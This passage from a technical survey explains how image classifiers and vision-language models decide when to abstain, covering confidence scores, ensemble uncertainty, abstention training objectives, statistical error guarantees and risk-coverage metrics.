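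At a high temperature, the score depends mainly on how far the top raw score exceeds the average. This helps with unfamiliar images if they produce weak raw scores for every class, and it could help with the black photograph for the same reason. But ties become harder to catch. Suppose one image has raw scores of 10 for two classes and 0 for the other eight, while a second has 6 for one class and 0 for the other nine. At a temperature of 1, their largest outputs are 0.50 and 0.98, so the classifier abstains on the tied image first. At a temperature of 100, they are 0.108 and 0.106, so the tied image gets the higher confidence score.

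### Distances between features

Other scores compare an image's features with those of the training images. The Mahalanobis score takes three steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and average the features of each class c to get a mean, μ_c.
2. Calculate a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the features vary around their class means and how they vary together.
3. For a new image with features φ(x), measure the distance to every class mean and keep the smallest.

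distance² = smallest over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales distance relative to the usual variation within a class. If one feature typically varies by 10 units and another by 1, a gap of 10 units counts as a distance of 1 in the first feature and 10 in the second. The classifier abstains when the smallest distance is too large.

A distance score should catch a truck, whose features probably lie far from those of every mammal. A donkey shares many features with zebras, so it may lie close to the zebra mean. A mark halfway between a 4 and a 9 lies between the two classes, where the training set contains other ambiguous marks, so it isn't far from either. The donkey and the halfway mark can therefore both score like ordinary images.

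Mahalanobis distance also assumes that each class forms a single cloud around its mean. VisAlign's kangaroo class includes wallabies, and if the network represents the two as separate clouds, the class mean falls in the gap between them. An image there would look typical even though no training image resembles it. The k-nearest-neighbour score avoids this assumption. It stores the features of the training images, sorts them by distance from the new image, and uses the distance to the k-th closest:

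score = −‖φ(x) − φ_(k)‖

Here φ_(k) stands for the features of the k-th nearest training image. An image in the empty gap now gets a low score. The donkey and the halfway mark remain difficult, because both may have many close neighbours. Comparing the new image only with training images of the predicted class makes the test stricter. Shin and Kim do this with k = 100.

Neither distance measures whether an image is readable. The black photograph gets a low score only if the network maps dark images to an unusual region of its feature space. Engineers have to check this for each network.

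OpenMax turns distance into an output for "unknown". It averages the features of the training images that the network classified correctly in each class, then fits a curve to the largest distances from that average. For a new image, the curve gives a weight w_k between 0 and 1, which is high when the image is unusually far from class k. OpenMax moves that share of the raw score z_k to the unknown class:

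new score for class k = (1 − w_k) · z_k

score for "unknown" = w_1 z_1 + … + w_n z_n

The full method adjusts only the highest-scoring classes and reduces the lower-ranked of these by less. Softmax then converts the scores into outputs. Suppose an image has a raw score of 8 for zebra and 0 for the other nine mammals. A weight of 0.75 moves 6 of zebra's 8 points to "unknown", which gives "unknown" an output of 0.96. A weight of 0.25 moves only 2 points, and zebra's output is 0.96. A donkey close enough to the zebra average would get the lower weight and be classified as a zebra.

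OpenMax can leave a tie between two classes almost unchanged. If both classes have raw scores of 8 and weights of 0.1, each gets an output of about 0.50 and "unknown" gets about 0.002. The classifier still needs a threshold on the largest output to abstain on a tie like this.

### Several networks instead of one

Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's internal units at each training step. Engineers normally stop using it after training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on and runs the same image through a single network N times, producing N slightly different sets of outputs.

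A deep ensemble trains N networks separately from different random starting values. It costs about N times as much to train and to run. In both methods, the usual final output is the average,

average output for class k = (p_k from run 1 + … + p_k from run N) / N

and its largest value or its entropy can serve as the score. An ensemble should catch the halfway mark, because every network gives a split output. It may also catch unfamiliar or unreadable images, if the networks respond to them differently.

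However, the networks usually learn from the same training data, so they can make the same mistake. If zebras are the only horse-like animals in the data, every network may learn that a horse-like body means "zebra". They then all give the donkey a high zebra output, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look reliable.

Rabanser proposes getting several answers with less computation by using checkpoints, which are copies of a single network that engineers save as it trains. A simple version of the score is the share of checkpoints that gave the same class as the finished network, with later checkpoints counting more. The answer is stable if 39 of 40 checkpoints classify a picture as a dog, and unstable if they keep switching between cat and dog, even when the finished network's output is high.

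This score requires no change to the network or its training, but it does need checkpoints saved during training. Checkpoints from one training run also share a history, whereas separately trained networks can reach quite different solutions. A mistake that appears early and never changes, such as calling the donkey a zebra, counts as stable under this score.

### Splitting an ensemble's entropy

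An ensemble seems to offer something that a single output cannot, which is a way to separate ambiguity from ignorance. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the standard formula:

disagreement = entropy of the average output − average entropy of the individual outputs

The total entropy is the average of the networks' own entropies plus their disagreement. Suppose two networks each give an image 0.5 for tiger and 0.5 for bear. Their average output is 50/50, so the total entropy is 0.69. Each network's own entropy is also 0.69, so the disagreement is zero. For another image, one network gives tiger an output of 1 and the other gives bear an output of 1. The average output is again 50/50 and the total entropy is again 0.69, but each network's own entropy is zero, so all of the total is disagreement.

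The usual interpretation is that the first image is ambiguous, because every network splits its probability the same way, and that the training data did not determine the answer for the second. On this interpretation, average entropy measures ambiguity, and disagreement measures uncertainty due to insufficient training data. The choice between these quantities affects when an ensemble abstains. Lee and colleagues used average entropy as their ensemble's probability of abstaining, so that probability would be zero for the second image, even though the two networks each predict a different class with certainty.

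This interpretation can fail in two ways. If none of the networks has learned to recognize what an image shows and each gives equal probability to every class, average entropy is at its maximum and disagreement is zero, so ignorance looks like ambiguity. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists the fact that disagreement is not highest under complete ignorance among the formula's known defects. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the same criticism in terms of where disagreement does peak. It peaks when each network assigns near-certainty to a different class, but one could argue that ignorance is greatest when the networks' outputs are spread evenly over all possible combinations of class probabilities. The second failure occurs when every network labels the donkey a zebra with high confidence. Both quantities are then near zero, although none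 of the networks was trained on images of donkeys.

A further problem is purely arithmetical. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, show that a small ensemble cannot produce every combination of average entropy and disagreement. Take five networks, four of which give tiger an output of 1:

| Fifth network's output for bear | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
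|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the first row, about two-thirds of the total counts as ambiguity, although four of the five networks are certain of the class. With two classes, no other set of five outputs with the same total has a larger share of disagreement. So when the networks are nearly certain and nearly agree, most of the remaining uncertainty must count as ambiguity, whatever its cause. Christensen and colleagues prove where this limit lies for two classes and conjecture where it lies for more. The limit applies only when average entropy is at most log 2 / N, where N is the number of networks, so it affects larger ensembles less.

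The restriction matters in practice because larger networks tend to give more confident outputs. Christensen and colleagues trained networks with about 4 million to 41 million parameters on photographs and handwritten digits, leaving out three classes to use as unfamiliar images. As the networks grew, disagreement's share of the total fell to about 20%. Contrary to the usual interpretation, average entropy often detected the missing classes better than disagreement.

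Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested the separation on ImageNet with twelve methods that produce several outputs per image, including Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. For every method, the two quantities ranked images in much the same order, with rank correlations from 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, so the networks learn less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

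Mucsányi and colleagues had more success pairing two unrelated scores. Mahalanobis distance was the best of their methods at detecting mildly corrupted photographs, and it was uncorrelated with disagreement among the people who had labelled the images. Nearly all the other methods had correlations of 0.37 to 0.46 with human disagreement. The correlation between Mahalanobis distance and an ordinary network's score was only 0.15. However, the team had tuned the Mahalanobis method on the same strength of corruption, and its advantage disappeared when they made the corruption one step stronger.

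*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) accepts that ignorance and ambiguity often cannot be separated, but defends disagreement as a score because it has worked for detecting unfamiliar images and errors. Its record is weaker when ignorance and ambiguity occur together. *An Isotropic Approach* cites a 2025 study by Tomov and colleagues in which existing measures of ignorance fell to near chance when the data were ambiguous. A classifier that must abstain for either reason can use the total entropy without separating the two.

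### Why recalibration rarely changes what a classifier refuses

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the classifier is right. For example, it should be right on 80% of the images with a score of 0.8. Networks are often overconfident. Engineers can correct this after training by rescaling the scores, but this helps with abstention less than it might seem to.

Squaring every confidence score for the ten images in the first worked example changes the two lowest scores from 0.60 and 0.45 to 0.36 and 0.20, but they still belong to the same two images. A classifier that refuses the lowest-scoring 20% therefore refuses the same images as before and makes the same errors on the rest. The same holds for any monotone rescaling, meaning one that preserves the order of the scores. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that monotone rescaling cannot improve selective risk at a given coverage.

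Calibration matters for Chow's rule because its threshold is a true probability. If engineers instead choose the threshold on labelled images to reach a certain coverage, calibration makes no difference.

Temperature scaling, the most common correction, is a partial exception. It divides the raw scores by a single temperature, as ODIN does, and chooses that temperature to improve calibration. With two classes it preserves the order of the images. With three or more, it can occasionally swap two of them. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three classes:

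| | Raw scores | Largest output at T = 1 | Largest output at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| Image B | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

At a temperature of 1, the classifier refuses image B first because that image's top two classes are almost tied. At a temperature of 3, it refuses image A first because a higher temperature gives more weight to the third class, which is much further behind for image B. Rabanser and Papernot consider such swaps rare. In their tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but barely changed how well the scores ranked errors. Mucsányi and colleagues found the same on ImageNet.

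Some corrections to confidence scores make them worse at ranking images. Histogram binning sorts the scores into a few ranges and gives every image in a range the same score. If all scores from 0.9 to 1 become 0.96, the classifier can no longer abstain on an image that scored 0.91 while accepting one that scored 0.99.

A score can improve the ranking only if it uses information that the largest output lacks. Two images may both have a largest output of 0.95, but one may have no close neighbours in the training data, or four other networks may give it a different class. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests, ensembles of five networks improved the ranking most. But in Mucsányi and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, most methods, including ensembles, ranked errors about as well as a single ordinary network. All their networks started from pretrained versions of the same design, which may have made the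 members of each ensemble too similar.

Rabanser and Papernot also describe a way to check whether the confidence score could be improved. Engineers can train a second model to predict which answers are wrong. If it predicts errors better than the confidence score does, the score ranks some images badly.

### Comparisons on recent networks

In October 2026, Shin and Kim compared 20 scores on 77 difficult versions of ImageNet's test images, including corrupted photographs, drawings and photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong. Every image belonged to one of the classifier's classes, so the test measures how well a score detects wrong answers, not how well it detects objects outside those classes. The table shows how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one on three networks of different designs. Random scores would give 50%.

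| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax output | 85.4% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| Largest raw score | 80.2% | 80.8% | 78.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.3% | 80.7% | 77.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 49.4% | 52.5% | 68.4% |
| Shin and Kim's combination | 85.5% | 85.8% | 84.1% |

The oldest and simplest score beat both distances on all three networks. On ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis distance did worse than guessing, meaning that the images the network got wrong tended to look more typical than the ones it got right. Mahalanobis distance worked fairly well on ConvNeXt-B, so a good result on one network is weak evidence that a score will work on another.

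Shin and Kim's CANARY combines the classifier's largest output with a distance computed from its features. It first removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most, because these mainly separate the classes, and the largest output already reflects that separation. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance from the image to the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class. It then converts the distance and the largest output to percentiles and combines their logarithms, giving the largest output 70% to 95% of the weight.

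Across five networks, the combination matched or beat the largest output in 382 of 385 tests on the main measure. But the average gains in the table were less than one percentage point, and were smallest where the largest output already worked well. Shin and Kim acknowledge that the combination can't detect an image whose features are typical of the wrong class, and the donkey may be such an image.

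The scores rank differently when the task is to detect unfamiliar images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 scores on 56 versions of the ResNet-50 network that differed only in their training. For three scores, the table again gives the chance that an image of the first kind scores higher than one of the second. The third score, GRAM, uses statistics from many layers of the network.

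| Comparison | Largest output | Nearest neighbours | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| right answers vs wrong answers | 84.8% | 63.2% | 50.0% |
| right answers vs unfamiliar images | 90.7% | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| wrong answers vs unfamiliar images | 67.7% | 84.0% | 89.7% |

Krumpl and colleagues criticize the largest output for its low 67.7%, because it separates the network's errors from unfamiliar images poorly. This does little harm for abstention, since the classifier should refuse both. GRAM's 89.7% in the same row is worse for this purpose, because GRAM rates wrong answers on familiar classes as safe as right ones. If a system only has to decide whether to answer, the first two rows matter most, and the largest output leads in both. The third row also matters if the system has to treat unfamiliar objects differently from likely errors, for example by sending them to a different expert.

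No score was best for every version of the network. The kind of unfamiliar image explained about 34% of the variation in the results, and unlisted classes that resemble listed ones, like the donkey, were the hardest to detect. The match between score and training method explained another 21%. Some training methods that made the network more accurate also made unfamiliar images harder to detect, but this generally had less effect on scores that use distances or feature statistics.

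Deliberate noise exposes similar differences. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) altered images so that they looked almost unchanged but the network's response changed. Several established scores then did little better than guessing on at least one of four networks, and different scores failed on different networks. A combination of three signals had the best average on all four. One of these signals compares the outputs for an image with those for its mirror image and a slightly cropped copy. This assumes that flipping an image doesn't change its class, which is true of a zebra but not of many handwritten digits.

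## Classifiers trained or instructed to abstain

The scores in the previous section come from networks trained only to classify images. Engineers can also train a network to abstain, so that it learns which images to refuse while it learns the classes. Three methods from 2019 and 2020 became models for later work.

### Three training objectives

Training lowers a number called the loss. For an ordinary classifier, the loss on one image is −log p_y, where p_y is the output for the labelled class. The loss is 0 when p_y is 1 and grows as p_y falls.

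Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, argued that a network that may skip some images should train with that in mind. They compare it to a student who has to answer only five of ten exam questions and therefore studies the five easiest topics. Their network has an extra output g, between 0 and 1, and it answers when g is above 0.5. The engineer picks a target coverage c, and training minimises

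loss = (average of g × ordinary loss) / (average of g) + 32 · max(0, c − average of g)²

The first part is selective risk, computed with the ordinary loss instead of a count of errors. The second part is a penalty for answering too rarely. Suppose four images have ordinary losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0. If the model answers on all four, the first part is their average, 0.65. Setting g to 0 for the last image lowers the first part to 0.2 and coverage to 75%. With a target coverage of 75% there is no penalty, so abstaining on that image gives a lower total. With a target of 100% the penalty is 32 × 0.25², or 2, which brings the total to 2.2, so answering on all four is better.

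Another output, used only during training, classifies every image and contributes half of the total loss. Without it, the network would start fitting only a subset of the images before it had learned basic visual features, and that subset would tend to be the wrong one. The trained networks missed their coverage targets. One trained for 70% coverage on CIFAR-10 answered on 77% of test images, and one trained for 95% answered on 91%. Geifman and El-Yaniv corrected these errors by adjusting the threshold on g with separate images, which needed no labels.

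SelectiveNet needs a new network for each target coverage. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, avoided this by adding "abstain" as one more class and treating classification as a bet. The network divides one unit of money between the classes and a reserve. A bet on the right class pays o times the stake, and the reserve keeps its value:

loss = −log(o · p_y + p_abstain)

Liu and colleagues prove that the payoff o must lie between 1 and the number of classes. The classifier does best by always abstaining if o is below 1, and by never abstaining if o is above the number of classes.

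The payoff determines whether the network should abstain when two classes are equally likely. On CIFAR-10 the best network used a payoff of 2.2. If an image is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, betting half on each returns 1.1 whichever is right, while keeping everything in reserve returns 1, so the ideal "abstain" output is 0. With a payoff of 1.8, the same bet returns 0.9 and the ideal output is 1. A payoff of 2.2 still favors abstaining when one class has probability 0.5 and the rest is spread thinly over the other nine, where the ideal "abstain" output is about 0.92. A high payoff is therefore suitable for abstaining on images that don't resemble any particular class, but abstaining on a mark halfway between a 4 and a 9 requires a low one.

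Networks are harder to train with low payoffs. On CIFAR-10, networks with a payoff below 6.3 sometimes learned to abstain on everything, unless Liu and colleagues first trained them for 100 passes through the data with the ordinary loss. On handwritten digits, trained networks responded to ambiguity. When Liu and colleagues slowly rotated a 9 into a 6, the abstain output peaked as the predicted class changed. The two test digits with the highest abstain output did not look like numbers, whereas the two with the highest entropy under an ordinary network were a clear 2 and a clear 7.

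Neither method tells the network during training which images are doubtful. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, supply that signal from the network's own earlier predictions. Each training image has a target t, which starts at 1 for the labelled class. After an initial period, every pass through the data updates it:

new t = 0.9 · old t + 0.1 · p_y

loss = −[t · log p_y + (1 − t) · log p_abstain]

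If the network keeps giving the labelled class a probability of 0.2, t falls to 0.48 after ten passes and 0.30 after twenty. By then most of the loss pushes the network towards abstaining on that image. If the network gives the labelled class a high probability, t stays near 1 and training proceeds as usual.

The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 at several levels of coverage. The results in all four rows come from the same older network design, and the later papers copied the earlier papers' figures instead of rerunning the experiments.

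| Method | 100% coverage | 90% | 80% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, largest softmax output | 6.79% | 2.89% | 1.05% | 0.42% |
| SelectiveNet | 6.79% | 2.43% | 0.86% | 0.32% |
| Deep Gamblers | 6.12% | 2.19% | 0.66% | 0.43% |
| Self-Adaptive Training | 6.05% | 1.93% | 0.67% | 0.34% |

At 80% coverage of 10,000 test images, the best method made about 53 errors and the ordinary network made about 84. But the last two networks were already more accurate when they answered on every image, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from better choices of which images to refuse.

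### Better classifiers with worse selectors

Feng and colleagues separated the two in 2023. They trained networks with these objectives, then ignored the learned selector and used the largest softmax output of the same network instead. This usually gave fewer errors. Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, repeated the comparison on two sets of photographs with 100 classes each. These are the error rates at 50% coverage:

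| Training method | CIFAR-100, learned selector | CIFAR-100, largest output | ImageNet-100, learned selector | ImageNet-100, largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet | 10.4% | 4.2% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Deep Gamblers | 13.5% | 4.4% | 18.9% | 6.2% |
| SYNC | 4.0% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 5.6% |

Mishra and colleagues give a plausible reason for the failures. A selector learns from the network's losses on its training images, but a large network eventually classifies nearly all of those images correctly, which leaves the selector few examples of the mistakes it is supposed to predict.

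Their own method, SYNC, adds a term to SelectiveNet's loss that penalises the squared difference between g and the largest softmax output (or a power of it). On ImageNet-100, the selector beat the softmax output of its own network at every coverage from 90% down to 20%. At 20% and 10% coverage, it still lost to SelectiveNet using the largest softmax output to decide when to abstain. On CIFAR-100 the softmax output was slightly better at most levels, and on photographs of car models the two were nearly equal. A learned selector can therefore work, but an engineer should always compare it with the largest softmax output of the same network, which the network already produces.

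Language models show a similar pattern. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that the apparent advantage of training a model to abstain comes mostly from better answers, and that the model gets only a little better at deciding when to abstain.

Whoever controls a model's training can also misuse abstention. Rabanser shows that a model's owner can make it artificially uncertain about chosen inputs while keeping its accuracy high. A company could then refuse service to particular people and cite the model's uncertainty as the reason. The proposed defence combines an audit of the confidence scores with cryptographic proof that the audited model is the one in use.

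### Learning from people's disagreement

Self-Adaptive Training finds doubtful images through the network's own predictions. Another source is the human label distribution, as collected in CIFAR-10H. If a share h_k of people chose class k, the loss for that image becomes

loss = −[h_1 log p_1 + … + h_n log p_n]

The cross-entropy loss against the human shares is lowest when the outputs equal those shares. For a face that 70% of people called surprised and 30% called afraid, outputs of 0.7 and 0.3 give a loss of 0.61, and outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.39. If the only label is "surprise", the same two sets of outputs give losses of 0.36 and 0.01, so training pushes the network towards certainty.

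A single label thus carries no information about how ambiguous its image is. Many similar images can make up for this if different people gave them different labels, because the output that fits them all best is the average of those labels. However, a large network can memorise the labels instead of averaging them. When Huang and colleagues gave 40% of CIFAR-10's training images random labels, an ordinary network still fitted nearly all of them. Taking a majority vote removes the disagreement between labellers before training starts. Rabanser and Papernot recommend collecting several labels per image as one way to reduce the part of a selective classifier's error that comes from noise.

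Peterson and colleagues trained networks on the CIFAR-10H distributions instead of single labels. This made the outputs more like people's answers, improved performance on images from other sources and made the networks harder to fool with adversarial noise. These results are about classification and don't show how much such training improves the choice of images to refuse.

CIFAR-10H's label distributions cannot be used to train a network to abstain, because its survey did not let people abstain. When people could not make out a photograph, their guesses were scattered, and a network trained on those guesses learns to spread its outputs in the same way. In a survey that allowed abstention, if 60% of people answered "tiger" and 40% abstained, the same loss would train an eleventh output, for abstention, towards 0.4. VisAlign's survey collected answers of this kind, but only for test images.

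Training on human answers also teaches the classifier to be uncertain where people are. If people split evenly between two labels for a dark picture that the network could classify correctly, the loss pushes the network's outputs toward 50/50. This is desirable if the classifier should abstain where people would be unsure, but harmful if the goal is to make few errors. In that case, a better target is a label known from other evidence, such as the original picture before it was darkened.

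### Examples of images to refuse

Engineers can train a network to abstain by using images of things outside its listed classes, such as donkeys and trucks. They can add a "none" output and train it on these images with the ordinary loss. Alternatively, they can keep the original outputs and train the network to spread them evenly on these images, which lowers its largest output.

A network trained with a "none" class learns to refuse images similar to that class's examples. Examples of trucks and cups may teach it little about refusing donkeys, and no collection covers everything a camera might record. A fair test therefore uses images outside the listed classes, of kinds that were absent from training. In practice, the choice of examples also determines what the network learns to refuse. Putting drawn zebras in the "none" class trains it to refuse them, as VisAlign requires, while putting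 them in the zebra class trains it to label them as zebras, which ImageNet-R rewards.

With such examples, a classifier can estimate the probability u that an image shows none of the listed classes. Let p be the probability that its top class is right if the image does show one of them. An answer is then right with probability (1 − u) · p, so Chow's rule, with a refusal cost of d, becomes

answer if (1 − u) · p ≥ 1 − d; otherwise abstain.

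Suppose d = 0.1, which sets the threshold at 0.9. An image of a donkey might have p = 0.95 for "zebra" and u = 0.3. Then p(1 − u) is 0.67, so the classifier abstains. It also abstains on some images that would pass separate checks on p and u. For example, an image with p = 0.93 and u = 0.05 would pass both checks, but p(1 − u) is 0.88, just below the threshold.

Naming an unlisted object may do more harm than confusing two listed ones. If it costs e, the classifier should answer when

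u · e + (1 − u) · (1 − p) ≤ d

When p = 0.95 and u = 0.03, the left side is 0.08 if e = 1, so the classifier answers, and 0.14 if e = 3, so it abstains.

The value of u depends on how common unlisted images are in deployment, which the training set may misrepresent. A network trained on equal numbers of listed and unlisted images might output 0.5 for "none" for an image. If only 1% of the images in deployment are unlisted, the correct probability for that image is 0.01. Without this correction, the classifier will abstain far too often.

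*Selective Classification under Distribution Shifts* also treats likely errors and unfamiliar images as one problem, because the aim in both cases is reliable answers on the images the classifier accepts. It warns that several confidence scores based on softmax depend on the scale of the classifier's raw scores. For example, doubling raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 raises the largest softmax output from 0.67 to 0.87 without changing the order of the classes. The paper proposes margin-based confidence scores computed directly from the raw scores.

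### Guarantees on the error rate

None of these methods guarantees a particular error rate. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv provided such a guarantee by choosing the threshold with a statistical bound on selective risk. Their method works with any confidence score, learned or not, but it needs labelled images that were not used in training.

If a classifier with a true error rate of r accepts m of these images, the chance that it makes no errors is (1 − r)^m. At an error rate of 5%, that chance drops below 5% once m reaches 59. So after 59 accepted images without an error, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 5%. When there are some errors, the Clopper-Pearson bound gives the upper limit on the true rate.

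Engineers usually try many thresholds and keep the best, and one of them may look good by luck. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, handles this as follows:

1. Fix the candidates in advance. Five scores, 21 thresholds and three sizes of calibration set make 315 rules.
2. Divide the permitted 5% chance of being wrong by 315, so that all the bounds hold together with 95% confidence.
3. Compute the upper bound on the error rate for each rule.
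4. Among the rules whose bound is below the target, use the one that accepts the most images.

With the correction for 315 rules, certifying a 5% error rate takes 171 accepted images without an error, compared with 59 for a single rule. Using 250 calibration images from CIFAR-10, Gogulapati could not certify that rate with a feature distance, alone or combined with entropy and the largest output. With 1,000 images, the entropy score was certified, and the classifier answered on 84.8% of the test images. Its actual error rate was 2.05%, well under the target, because the bound allows for chance variation in the calibration sample. That allowance reduces coverage.

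Conformal prediction, which Gogulapati calls the best-known relative of this approach, returns a set of classes instead of a single class. With 99 labelled images, for example, it computes 1 minus the classifier's output for the true class on each image and finds the 90th smallest value, say 0.8. For a new image, it returns every class with an output of at least 0.2, which is 1 minus 0.8. If the new image comes from the same source as the labelled ones, the value for its true class is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so the set contains the true class with a probability of at least 90%.

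The mark halfway between a 4 and a 9 would get the list {4, 9}, which gives a clerk more information than an abstention. A system can also answer only when the list has exactly one class and abstain otherwise, but those answers may be correct less than 90% of the time. For example, if half of all images get a single class and all the misses, which are 10% of images, fall in that half, 20% of the answers are wrong.

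An overall limit on errors can also hide failures on a rare class. If 20 of 1,000 moles are melanomas, a classifier that calls every mole harmless has an error rate of 2% and misses every cancer. *Classification with Abstention under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) sets a separate limit for each of two classes. Its method learns two regions, one for images that could be harmless and one for images that could be melanoma. At most a share α_0 of harmless moles may fall outside the first region, and at most a share α_1 of melanomas outside the second. The classifier abstains where the regions overlap, and training minimizes the overlap. With α_1 = 5%, the classifier may miss at most one of the 20 melanomas.

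With limited data, the method may slightly exceed each limit. The permitted excess for a class is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its number of training images, so with 980 harmless moles and 20 melanomas, it is about seven times as large for the melanomas. Kalan and colleagues can remove the excess, on average, by sometimes replacing a region at random with the whole space of images, which makes the classifier abstain more.

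This method abstains only on ambiguous images. By convention, it assigns an image in neither region to the first class, so it could classify a photograph of a shoe as a harmless mole. If the labelled images are all moles, the other guarantees don't cover such errors either, because they apply only to images like the labelled ones.

### When the images change

These guarantees all hold only if future images come from the same source as the labelled ones, and none of them applies to a particular image. A classifier with a certified error rate of 5% can be wrong on 90% of images of some rare kind.

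Suppose the wildlife park certifies a threshold on daytime pictures, and the classifier is wrong on 2% of those it accepts. The park then starts recording at night. If a fifth of the accepted pictures are now night pictures and the classifier gets 30% of them wrong, the overall error rate is 7.6%. The 5% certificate was correct for the daytime pictures, but it doesn't cover the new mix. For the same reason, a conformal list can miss the true class more often than promised.

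Rabanser and Papernot treat a change in where the images come from as a separate source of error, which can be reduced by adapting the network to the new images or by giving more weight to training images that resemble them. Restoring the guarantee on the error rate requires labelled images from the new source. Labels for the park's darkest pictures would have to come from the infrared camera, and without them the park cannot certify any error rate.

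### Asking a vision-language model to decline

A company that rents a vision-language model from its developer usually cannot change the model's training, but it can change the prompt. The simplest change is to add an option such as "none of these" to the list of classes. This option suits the donkey better than a blacked-out tiger, because tiger is on the list and donkey is not. Offering "none of these" and "cannot tell from this image" as separate options distinguishes the two reasons for abstaining, which VisAlign's survey did not do.

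An instruction to decline when unsure doesn't require a list of possible answers, so it also works for open questions. But the word "unsure" doesn't set a particular threshold. Two wordings may give different coverage, and the engineer can measure the difference only by running both on labelled images.

An engineer can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage and compare that with a threshold, like any other score. The procedure for bounding selective risk applies unchanged, as long as the question and the kind of image stay the same. But if the model outputs "95%" nearly every time, no threshold is useful.

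Unreadable images are a hard test for all three approaches. Current models can resort to guessing on badly blurred pictures, so they should answer less often as the evidence disappears. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that this can fail to happen. Raising the threshold may smoothly lower coverage and errors on ordinary inputs, yet removing the evidence from the video does not lower the model's confidence as it should. An engineer can easily run the same check on still images by asking each question with the original photograph, a heavily blurred copy and a blank one, then comparing coverage at a fixed threshold. If the model still answers most questions about the blank images, its stated confidence depends more on the wording of the question or the popularity of an answer than on anything in the picture.

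## Scoring abstention against the classifier's errors

The error rates at 80% or 50% coverage in the previous section each compare classifiers at a single threshold. A user may choose a different threshold, and the classifier that does better at 50% coverage can do worse at 90%. Researchers therefore also use metrics that summarize performance across all thresholds. These metrics depend only on how each test image's confidence score ranks among the others and whether the classifier's answer matches the recorded label.

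### The risk-coverage curve

To draw a risk-coverage curve, a tester sorts the test images from highest to lowest confidence score. The classifier answers on the top image, then the top two, and so on, while the tester plots selective risk against coverage. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, drew this curve for a network on 10,000 CIFAR-100 images. Selective risk was about 29% at full coverage and about 6% at half coverage. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have put every error last and kept the risk at zero up to 71% coverage.

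Suppose classifiers A and B each classify ten images and get two wrong. When each classifier's answers are ranked from most to least confident, A's errors are at ranks 1 and 10, and B's are at ranks 5 and 6.

| Coverage | 10% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk of A | 100% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 11% | 20% |
| Selective risk of B | 0% | 0% | 20% | 33% | 22% | 20% |

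The curves cross at 50% coverage. B is better below that point and A above it, so a user who knows the required coverage can choose between them using the table. Many papers therefore report risk at several fixed coverages. Gogulapati, for example, reports it at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%.

A user can also set a target accuracy and find the highest coverage at which a classifier reaches it. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) did this for 523 ImageNet classifiers. EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM, but it could not exceed 95% accuracy at any coverage, while ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%.

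### One number for the whole curve

The most common summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, which Geifman and colleagues introduced. It is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. With N test images,

R_k = (errors among the k most confident answers) / k

AURC = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N) / N

A's ten risks are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/9, then 2/10, and they average 0.30. B's risks average 0.15. Random confidence scores would give an expected risk of 20% at every coverage, and so an AURC of 0.20. A's ranking is therefore worse than random by this measure, and B's is better.

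Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero, because the classifier must eventually answer on the images it gets wrong. With both errors at the bottom, the AURC would be 0.03. Excess AURC subtracts this minimum, which leaves 0.27 for A and 0.12 for B. On a large test set with an error rate of r, the minimum is approximately

r + (1 − r) · ln(1 − r)

Geifman and colleagues subtracted the minimum AURC to make results comparable across problems, but Galil and colleagues showed that excess AURC still depends on the classifier's accuracy. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) normalises the excess by dividing it by the difference between the overall error rate and the minimum AURC. A perfect ranking then scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average. A scores 1.61 and B scores 0.70.

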